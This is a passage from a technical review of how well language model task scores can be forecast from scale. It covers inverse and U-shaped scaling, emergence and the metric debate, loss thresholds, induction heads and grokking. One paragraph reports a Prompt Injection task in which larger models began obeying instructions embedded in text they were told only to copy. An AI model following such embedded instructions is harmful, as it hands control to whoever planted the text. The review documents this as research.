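Both columns show the same models and task scores, and only the horizontal axis has changed. The code in RedPajama probably explains the difference. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without helping it much on HellaSwag, so a model trained on C4 that has the same loss on code is likely to be better at everyday English. A developer who compares data mixtures by the loss at which models reach a given score could therefore prefer either mixture, depending on which held-out text is used to measure the loss.

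The details of the test matter too. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a published collection of small models, so Lourie, Hu and Cho could compare the two sets of results. They used 200 saved versions of the DataDecide models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss of all models on C4. Three tasks gave clearly different curves:

- **CommonsenseQA** rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved smoothly in DataDecide's. Gadre and colleagues' testing software offered fewer answer options, and the prompts differed as well.
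- **MMLU** improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
- **BoolQ**, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in DataDecide. Those models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend appeared in Gadre and colleagues' wider range.

A curve can also look irregular because the test is faulty. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out Social IQa because the software had marked the wrong answers as correct.

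### How far the 39% generalises

The BoolQ result suggests that the share of predictable tasks depends on the models in the study. Few of Gadre and colleagues' models had more than a billion parameters, and small models barely beat guessing on hard tasks. Larger models might reveal a clear trend on some tasks that looked trendless, or a break in the trend on some that looked predictable. Poor tuning could also make the results more irregular. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues argue that the tuning problems in loss forecasts also affect task forecasts, where they compound over several stages of training and many tests.

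The result also depends on which tasks were chosen. The 46 tasks aren't a random sample of everything a developer might want to predict. Even if they were, a count of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 53%.

Most studies that report success chose their tasks or models in ways that avoid irregular curves. Gadre and colleagues averaged scores over 17 tasks on which a small model already beat guessing. Hu and colleagues observe that averages follow smooth curves, while scores on single tasks may level off or get worse. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores on individual benchmarks, but they left out runs that scored close to chance and extrapolated only a short way.

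The studies also define predictability differently. Krajewski and colleagues count a task as predictable if their S-shaped curve extrapolates well. Lourie, Hu and Cho classify a steep S-shaped curve as a breakthrough, which counts against predictability, because it is hard to tell from the flat part when the rise will come. The same task could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

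These results are compatible. Forecasts for single tasks can work when small models have begun to learn the task and the test stays the same, but a developer who picks a task without checking its curve can't rely on that. Both results provide little evidence about the hardest tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that researchers had not tried earlier methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming problems. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better ways of measuring and fitting could make more tasks predictable.

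### How wrong answers affect the score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found one cause of irregular scores on multiple-choice tests. They followed individual questions through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of all the text it could produce.
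2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Count the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

The wrong options play no part until step 3. An imaginary question with three options shows what can happen then:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
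| Probability of the right answer | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Probability of wrong option B | 0.015 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| Probability of wrong option C | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Loss on the right answer, in nats | 3.91 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Right answer's share of the three | 44% | 40% | 60% |
| Result | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

From the small model to the medium one, the right answer becomes five times as likely and its loss falls by 1.6 nats, but option B becomes eight times as likely and overtakes the right answer. If a fifth of the questions on a test follow this pattern and the results on the others stay the same, accuracy drops by 20 percentage points and then recovers. A forecaster who tracked only the loss on right answers would see improvement throughout.

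Schaeffer and colleagues examined how common the problem is in five families of published models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at step 1, but only about 40% at step 3. Accuracy, the result of step 4, correlated with compute even less. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

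They also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit. It adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It barely helped, because it also depends on the shares of the wrong options.

Adding more questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If errors in the predicted probabilities were random, they would tend to cancel in an average. But accuracy depends on whether a specific wrong option becomes more probable than the right answer on each question, and the average probability of wrong answers over a whole test is a poor guide to how often this happens.

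A forecaster could try to predict the probability of every answer option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some basis for this, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute increased. However, among questions with the same probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such forecasts would work. Their explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't account for irregular scores on tasks where the model writes its own answer.

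### Scores that fall as models grow

On some tasks, larger models do consistently worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that contestants could not access. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won a prize.

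One of the winners was **Memo Trap**. In one example, the model has to write a quote ending in "heavy", and the prompt supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The options are "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models have memorized the proverb more strongly, so they are more likely to choose "fonder", against the instruction.

Another was **Hindsight Neglect**, in which the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The final question breaks this pattern. In one case, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he earns $5. The expected result was a loss of $46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake. Small models answer roughly at random, while larger ones follow the pattern in the examples and judge the bet by its outcome.

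McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the 11 results. Larger models may rely too much on memorised text, imitate common human errors, solve an easier problem that resembles the real one, or pick up an accidental pattern from the examples in the prompt. People had little trouble with the tasks, agreeing with the official answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked. The contest doesn't measure how common inverse scaling is, because the contestants were looking for tasks that show it.

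*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. These made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored between 48% and 68% on them, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored between 41% and 54%. Selecting problems by their results exaggerates this gap, because some will show a decline by chance. But OpenAI also found that performance on individual programming problems sometimes got worse with scale.

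### Curves that turn upward again

A downward trend can be as hard to extrapolate as an upward one. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six had become U-shaped, with scores that fell and then rose, and one improved at every size. The table gives the accuracy on six of the tasks:

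| Task | Questions | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 315 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Memo Trap | 936 | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| NeQA (questions with "not" added) | 300 | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Modus Tollens (a rule of logic) | 1,236 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Redefine (symbols with new meanings) | 1,244 | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
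| Repetitive Algebra | 1,000 | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

A forecaster who had seen only the two smallest models would have expected performance on Hindsight Neglect to keep getting worse. Even after an upturn, the largest model can still do poorly. On Memo Trap and NeQA, it was less accurate than the smallest model and scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task and score near chance. Medium-sized models learn the distractor, such as judging a bet by its outcome, and answer wrongly. Large models learn the real task. This explanation fits many of the curves, but they did not test it and call it speculative. It also gives no way to predict the model size at which performance will start to improve again.

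Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In a task called Prompt Injection, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on this task rose up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then fell. Small models could not do the task, medium-sized ones learned to copy the text, and larger ones began to follow the instructions in it.

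Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then reached 100% with GPT-4. Any forecast that extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline. McKenzie and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may not belong to the same series as the older models, and that the tested version may have had post-training. They also report that GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

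Later models have largely overcome several of these failures. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved when they reasoned for longer, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning. These models had all gone through post-training and could reason before answering, so their scores don't show how larger base models would have performed.

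The prompt can have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues found that adding one solved example to it made scaling U-shaped or flat on the four remaining inverse tasks. When the example also included the reasoning, the largest PaLM model's accuracy on NeQA rose from 40% to 89%.

Inverse scaling still occurs, though. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models make worse forecasts of some quantities, and that the pattern persists in the most advanced models it tested. When the same outputs were scored in two ways, the more capable models did better on a rule for yes-or-no predictions but worse on one that assesses the whole range of predicted values. The study attributes this to overcommitment.

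### Separating noise from real irregularity

Some curves look irregular only because the test has too few questions. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score on a 200-question test is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a score within 7 points of the true accuracy. Comparing two models is harder because both scores contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.5 ≈ 5 points.

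Suppose that a larger model is really 3 points better, with a true accuracy of 53% instead of 50%. On a 200-question test, it would still score lower than the smaller model about one time in four. A series of models that improve by 3 points at each step could easily produce a jagged curve that looks nonmonotonic. More questions reduce the problem:

| Questions | 95% margin for one score near 50% | 95% margin for the difference between two models |
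|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 14,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.2 points |

Models often miss the same questions, which makes comparisons on a shared test somewhat more precise than calculated here. But the calculation also leaves out differences between training runs, such as those caused by random seeds.

Noise hides trends most when models score near chance. On a test with four options, a model with a true accuracy of 27% is 2 points better than guessing, but the standard error on 200 questions is 3.1 points. The model would score below 25% on about a quarter of such tests. A curve fitted to several models in this range mostly follows the noise, even if true accuracy rises slowly with scale. Some of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho classified as noisy or trendless may therefore have regular curves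 that would show up on a longer test.

The same calculation shows which of PaLM's changes in accuracy are too large to be noise. On NeQA, accuracy rose by 2.6 points from the smallest model to the next, but the standard error of that difference is 4.1 points, so the rise may be noise. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell by 26.7 points between the same two models, more than seven times the standard error of 3.6, so a longer test would not remove the drop. McKenzie and colleagues required at least 300 questions for every contest entry and recommended about 1,000.

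A drop in accuracy that is too large to be noise may still not reflect a loss of ability. On the 1,236 questions in Modus Tollens, accuracy fell from 100% for the smallest PaLM model to 0% for the next size up, which sampling error can't explain. But the correct answer to every question was "yes", so the smallest model could have scored 100% by always preferring "yes", and the next 0% by always preferring "no", even if neither could apply the rule.

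## Abrupt gains in task scores and the effect of the metric

On some tasks, scores stay near zero or at the level of guessing across several model sizes, then rise sharply at the next size. A forecaster who extrapolates from the smaller models will wrongly predict that the larger one fails too. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps come from the models or from the metric. If the models improve smoothly even where their scores jump, a forecaster may be able to extrapolate that improvement instead.

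### Jumps recorded by 2022

The definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack, larger models have and extrapolation could not foresee comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected examples from earlier publications, including results on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests:

| Ability | Models | Smaller models | Larger model | Scale of the larger model |
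|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | Close to 0% | Well above 0% | 13 billion parameters, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Recovering a word from its scrambled letters (BIG-Bench) | LaMDA | Close to 0% | Well above 0% | About 68 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP |
| Answering truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | Chance | More than 20 points above chance | 280 billion parameters, 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
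| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Chinchilla | About 25%, which is chance | Well above chance | 70 billion parameters, 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Understanding a word in context (WiC) | PaLM | Chance | Above chance | 540 billion parameters, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

These are historical models, and current ones passed such levels long ago.

Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting uses solved examples that include intermediate steps, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. On maths word problems, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only for LaMDA models with at least 68 billion parameters (about 1.3 × 10²³ training FLOP).

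Two of the researchers sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classified 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, no model did better than chance, and the remaining 40 fit none of these groups. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent less often than the researchers had expected.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the training recipe. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though both had used more compute. A flat curve is also easy to misread. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context (WiC) test, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason, but PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and more compute.

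The series of models also had large gaps in compute. Gopher's jump on TruthfulQA is between two models whose compute differs by a factor of 43, and Chinchilla's jump on MMLU is between two that differ by a factor of 66. A steady climb over either range would look just as sudden, because nobody had trained a model in between.

### How a metric can bend a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. For tasks where the model writes an answer, their argument has five steps:

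1. Within a family of models, the loss *L* on the correct token falls smoothly as the models grow.
2. The probability of the correct token is *p* = *e*⁻ᴸ, so it rises smoothly too.
3. The metric gives credit only if all *n* tokens of the answer are right.
4. If errors at different tokens are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is *pⁿ*.
5. For a long answer, *pⁿ* stays close to zero until *p* is high, and then rises quickly.

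For an answer of 30 tokens, the arithmetic gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 55% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.90 removes three errors per answer but adds only 4 points to the score, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 removes less than one error and adds 33 points. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired an ability, although its accuracy per token had been improving all along.

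Improvement also becomes visible later when answers are longer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the delay for answers with *k* parts. If the error on each part falls as a power of scale with exponent *α*, a complete answer reaches a given high score at a scale about *k*¹ᐟᵅ times larger than a single part does. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the error on each part. To match the score on a single part, a four-part answer needs a quarter of the error on each part, which takes two tenfold increases, or 100 times the compute. A 30-part answer needs about 80,000 times as much.

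Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets about 0.12% of answers fully right has about a 78% chance of scoring zero on 200 questions, in which case it seems to lack the ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 12 right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test too few large models to see how the score rises.

Abrupt gains on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer can be a single letter. The score on a single question jumps when the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. The average over a test jumps only if this happens on many questions at about the same model scale, so the metric alone doesn't guarantee an abrupt rise.

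### Three tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, performance seemed to jump with model size on problems whose answers had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the curve became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. As expected, the share of fully correct answers fell roughly geometrically with answer length, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

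The second test covered published BIG-Bench results. Of the 39 metrics that task designers preferred, at most five ever showed a possible jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grading. This would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those two metrics anyway, but BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. The researchers also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

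For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any:

- **Reconstructing photographs.** Small networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, performance jumped.
- **Recognising handwritten characters.** A transformer's accuracy on single characters rose smoothly with size. When it had to classify several in a row correctly to get any credit, an apparently emergent ability appeared.
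- **Recognising handwritten digits.** The same all-or-nothing rule produced a jump in an older type of image network.

The image experiments prove that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic and LaMDA results address that question more directly, but they cover only two model families because outside researchers could not test Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

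The researchers also point out that some jumps may arise by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, so there are some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear.

Their paper explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities and argues only that some reported cases are mirages. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

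### Partial credit and the loss on answers

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation and judged it incomplete. On three BIG-Bench tasks where the model writes its answer, scores still jumped under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words. But BLEU and ROUGE are nonlinear despite giving partial credit. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the error rate per token sharply changed both scores, so this check can't rule out their explanation.

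The loss on the correct answers is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. Wei and colleagues measured it for LaMDA on six emergent tasks. On all six, the loss fell across small models whose scores were still near chance, so those models were making progress that didn't show up in their scores. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the score rose sharply, so the metric exaggerated a change of pace that was already present in the loss.

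On the three multiple-choice tasks, the losses on right and wrong answers fell together until the models reached a certain scale. The losses then diverged, and accuracy rose substantially.

### A threshold in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in task scores as pretraining loss fell, instead of as model size grew. They trained three main models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. The models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion. They tested a saved version of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

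They used 12 test sets, six in each language. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, but the tests fell into two groups:

| Tests | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, HellaSwag, RACE, WinoGrande and four Chinese tests of similar kinds | Improves from the beginning |
| MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K | Stays at chance until the loss reaches about 2.2, then climbs gradually |

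The threshold was about the same for all three main models. The 28 smaller models, none of which was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the four harder tests. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, a small model can gain an emergent ability by training on enough text.

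A loss threshold can be converted into a compute threshold. In the earlier imaginary law, the irreducible loss is 1.5 and ten times the compute removes 20% of the reducible loss, so the loss reaches a threshold of 2.2 at about 40 units of compute. A plot of the score against compute would be flat up to that point and then rise, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout. If the threshold were 2.15 instead, the rise would begin at about 85 units, so a small error in the threshold can double the estimate of the compute needed.

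Du and colleagues also tested the metric explanation. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which changes continuously, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not a sign of learning. With four options that are right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither does better than chance, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 only shows that the model has become less confident. On MMLU and C-Eval, the score dropped below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

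They apply the same objection to LaMDA's smooth Brier curves. By their reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than this baseline on the four tasks shown, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

These results are good evidence that some tasks have a flat region even under continuous metrics. However, the scores bend and then climb gradually, which is less abrupt than a leap from failure to success. The researchers tried continuous metrics only on the two exam tests. They scored GSM8K by counting only exactly correct final answers, so the metric could still explain the threshold there.

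The format of a test may also matter. Bhagia and colleagues' small models showed a usable trend on MMLU except when they had to answer with a letter, so scores on the same questions can have a flat region in one format but not in another. Format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with prompts similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions explains the difference.

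The value of 2.2 also holds only for this tokenizer and mixture of text, so a developer can't apply it to another model.

### Averages that hide several curves

Most scaling curves plot one training run at each size, so they can show a jump even if the chance that a run succeeds rises smoothly with size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many models trained on addition with different random seeds and tested on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, with few in between. The curve over the same range of sizes could be smooth or abrupt, depending on the seed.

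Suppose that every model scores either 5% or 95%, and that the share of high-scoring models at four successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average scores are then 14%, 32%, 59% and 86%, a fairly steady rise. But if researchers train just one model at each size, about 71% of such series will show a single jump from 5% to 95%. The jump can come at any of the three steps, so its position is weak evidence of the scale that the ability requires. Researchers need more runs at each size to see the steady rise, because a better metric won't reveal it. Few developers can afford those extra runs for large models.

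Averaging over questions can also mislead. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a test may mix easy and hard questions whose scores move in different directions. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of each, accuracy on the easy questions goes from 80% to 70%, 60% and then 70% across four models of increasing size, while accuracy on the hard ones goes from 20% to 30%, 40% and then 70%. The overall score is 50% for the first three models and 70% for the fourth. It stays flat at first because falling accuracy on the easy questions cancels out the steady improvement on the hard ones.

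### When only a complete answer is useful

A smooth metric is often a poor measure of what people need. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right number, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If the right answer is 5,234, edit distance scores 5,235 and 9,234 the same, though the second is a far worse estimate. If only fully correct answers are useful, the sharp rise in the 30-token example is a real change in the model's usefulness, even though its accuracy per token did not change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no research on whether people's own judgments have sharp thresholds.

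A developer can still forecast the sharp measure from the smooth one by extrapolating accuracy per token and then calculating the share of answers that are entirely correct. But the second step magnifies small errors in the first. If a developer predicts an accuracy of 0.95 per token for a 30-token answer, the predicted score is 21%. If the true accuracy is 0.94, the score is 16%, and if it is 0.96, the score is 29%.

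The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false. With an accuracy of 0.90 per token, 4% of answers would be fully correct if errors were independent, but 90% would be if all the errors fell in a tenth of the answers. A forecaster therefore has to know how errors cluster and whether they will cluster the same way in a larger model.

A smooth curve drawn after the models have been tested does not show that their scores could have been predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted how existing models' scores would change under other metrics, but they did not use small models to predict the score of a larger, untested one. Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve before the scores did, but said this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise sharply.

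### Three claims in one dispute

In the debate over emergence, people confuse three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the score jumps, that something inside the model changes abruptly, and that nobody could have predicted the jump.

The evidence shows that scores do jump for particular tasks, metrics and series of models. Both sides accept that GPT-3's share of correct sums stayed near zero and then rose steeply as model size increased. Rescoring the outputs with a different metric shows that the jump depends on the metric as well as the model, but the jump under the original metric is still real. For most recorded cases, we don't know how steep the rise would look with more model sizes, more seeds and longer tests.

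A task score alone can't show whether something inside the model changed abruptly, because a sharp rise in the score can come from smooth internal progress, as in the 30-token example. Zhao argues that a convincing case needs an identified internal mechanism and experiments that intervene on it. The best evidence of this kind comes from changes within a training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found that small models' probability of the correct token itself rose abruptly when certain internal patterns formed. This shows that sudden internal changes occur in some cases, but not that they caused the jumps between GPT-3, Gopher or PaLM models of different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all, and that it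 is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

Some jumps in task scores can be predicted. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on most HumanEval problems well, even though pass rates can rise steeply, because smaller models already solved those problems occasionally. But when every available measure is at chance, as on MMLU before the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found, the small models' results contain no trend to extrapolate. A developer who knew the threshold could use an ordinary loss forecast to predict when a model would reach it. The researchers, however, found it only by training models that passed it, and they note that the earlier trends may not hold for larger models.

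## Abrupt learning during training, and attempts to forecast it

Researchers check whether a model changes suddenly inside by saving copies of it at many points in one training run and examining how each copy works. In some runs, a new internal mechanism formed within a short stretch of training, and the loss dropped at the same time. The loss is a continuous measure, so the choice of metric can't explain these changes.

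### Induction heads

A transformer passes information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives the earlier tokens different weights and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose that a story mentions "Marta Quill" and later comes to "Marta" again, and that each name is one token:

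1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so "Quill" now carries a record that "Marta" came before it.
2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer searches for a token with that record and finds "Quill".
3. The later head copies "Quill" forward, which makes it a more probable next token.

The later head is the induction head. It works on sequences of random tokens too, so it is not a table of memorised phrases.

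Induction heads help with in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text better. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed and the difference rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of the run.

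The change was large enough to be visible in the overall loss curve as a bump, a short period in which the loss fell faster than before. In large models, it came 1 to 2% of the way through training. Some predictions got worse. For example, in the opening of a Harry Potter book, the loss on "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" rose because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times "Mrs" appeared earlier in the text.

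The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads cause in-context learning. Two experiments provide stronger evidence:

- **Changing the architecture.** An ordinary one-layer model can't form the circuit, because the second head needs the output of the first. Olsson and colleagues changed the heads so that each token could carry information about the previous one without an extra layer. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before.
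- **Removing heads.** In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads from the trained model eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The researchers did not remove heads from their large models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there. Large models may instead learn to combine layers in many ways at once, with induction heads being only one result. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. It reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

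In simple cases, it may be possible to predict when the circuit will form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Sudden syntax and grokking

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similar change in BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next token. In each of three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Two changes took place during the drop:

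1. Some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words. To predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, for example, the model could now draw on "builds" and "ugly".
2. Shortly afterwards, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics. The researchers then added a penalty to the training objective that discouraged heads from attending to grammatically related words. When they applied the penalty throughout training, BERT never showed the sudden gain in grammar. This is strong evidence that BERT needed these attention patterns to learn grammar.

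The patterns also seem to compete with other useful things the model could learn. Rewarding them throughout training improved the loss early on but made the final model worse. Suppressing them for only the first 3,000 steps led to a better model later, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

Grokking is a different kind of sudden change. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes it as a delayed switch from memorising to generalising. A network goes through the same training set many times and soon memorises it, but it still fails on new examples. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumps. Baherwani and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of the loss:

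| | Training loss | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning, as with induction heads and BERT's syntax | Drops suddenly | Improves at about the same time |
| Grokking | Has already converged | Improves suddenly, long afterwards |

Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so abrupt learning is the more relevant of the two for forecasting a pretraining run. It can still follow gradual progress that is hidden from view. In *Quiet Feature Learning*, networks trained on each example only once gradually developed useful internal features before they suddenly learned the whole task.

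### How sudden steps add up to a smooth loss

If models learn in sudden steps, the smoothness of most loss curves needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. The *k*-th most common skill is needed for a share of tokens proportional to

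*k*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾,

where *a* is a positive constant. Suppose that the loss on a token is higher by a fixed amount if the model lacks the skill it needs. The reducible loss is then proportional to the share of tokens that need a skill the model hasn't learned. After *n* skills, adding up the shares of all the remaining ones gives a total roughly proportional to *n*⁻ᵃ, which is a power law.

For a numerical example, let *a* be 0.3, and let the loss on a token be 1.5 nats if the model has the necessary skill and 3.5 if it doesn't:

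| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Overall loss | Drop in overall loss from the last skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.9% | 2.337 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 21.3% | 1.925 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 1.713 | 0.00006 |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 1.607 | 0.000003 |

Learning the thousandth skill cuts the loss by 2 nats on the tokens that need it, but by only 0.00006 nats overall, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. The drop when induction heads form is visible because they help with so many tokens at once.

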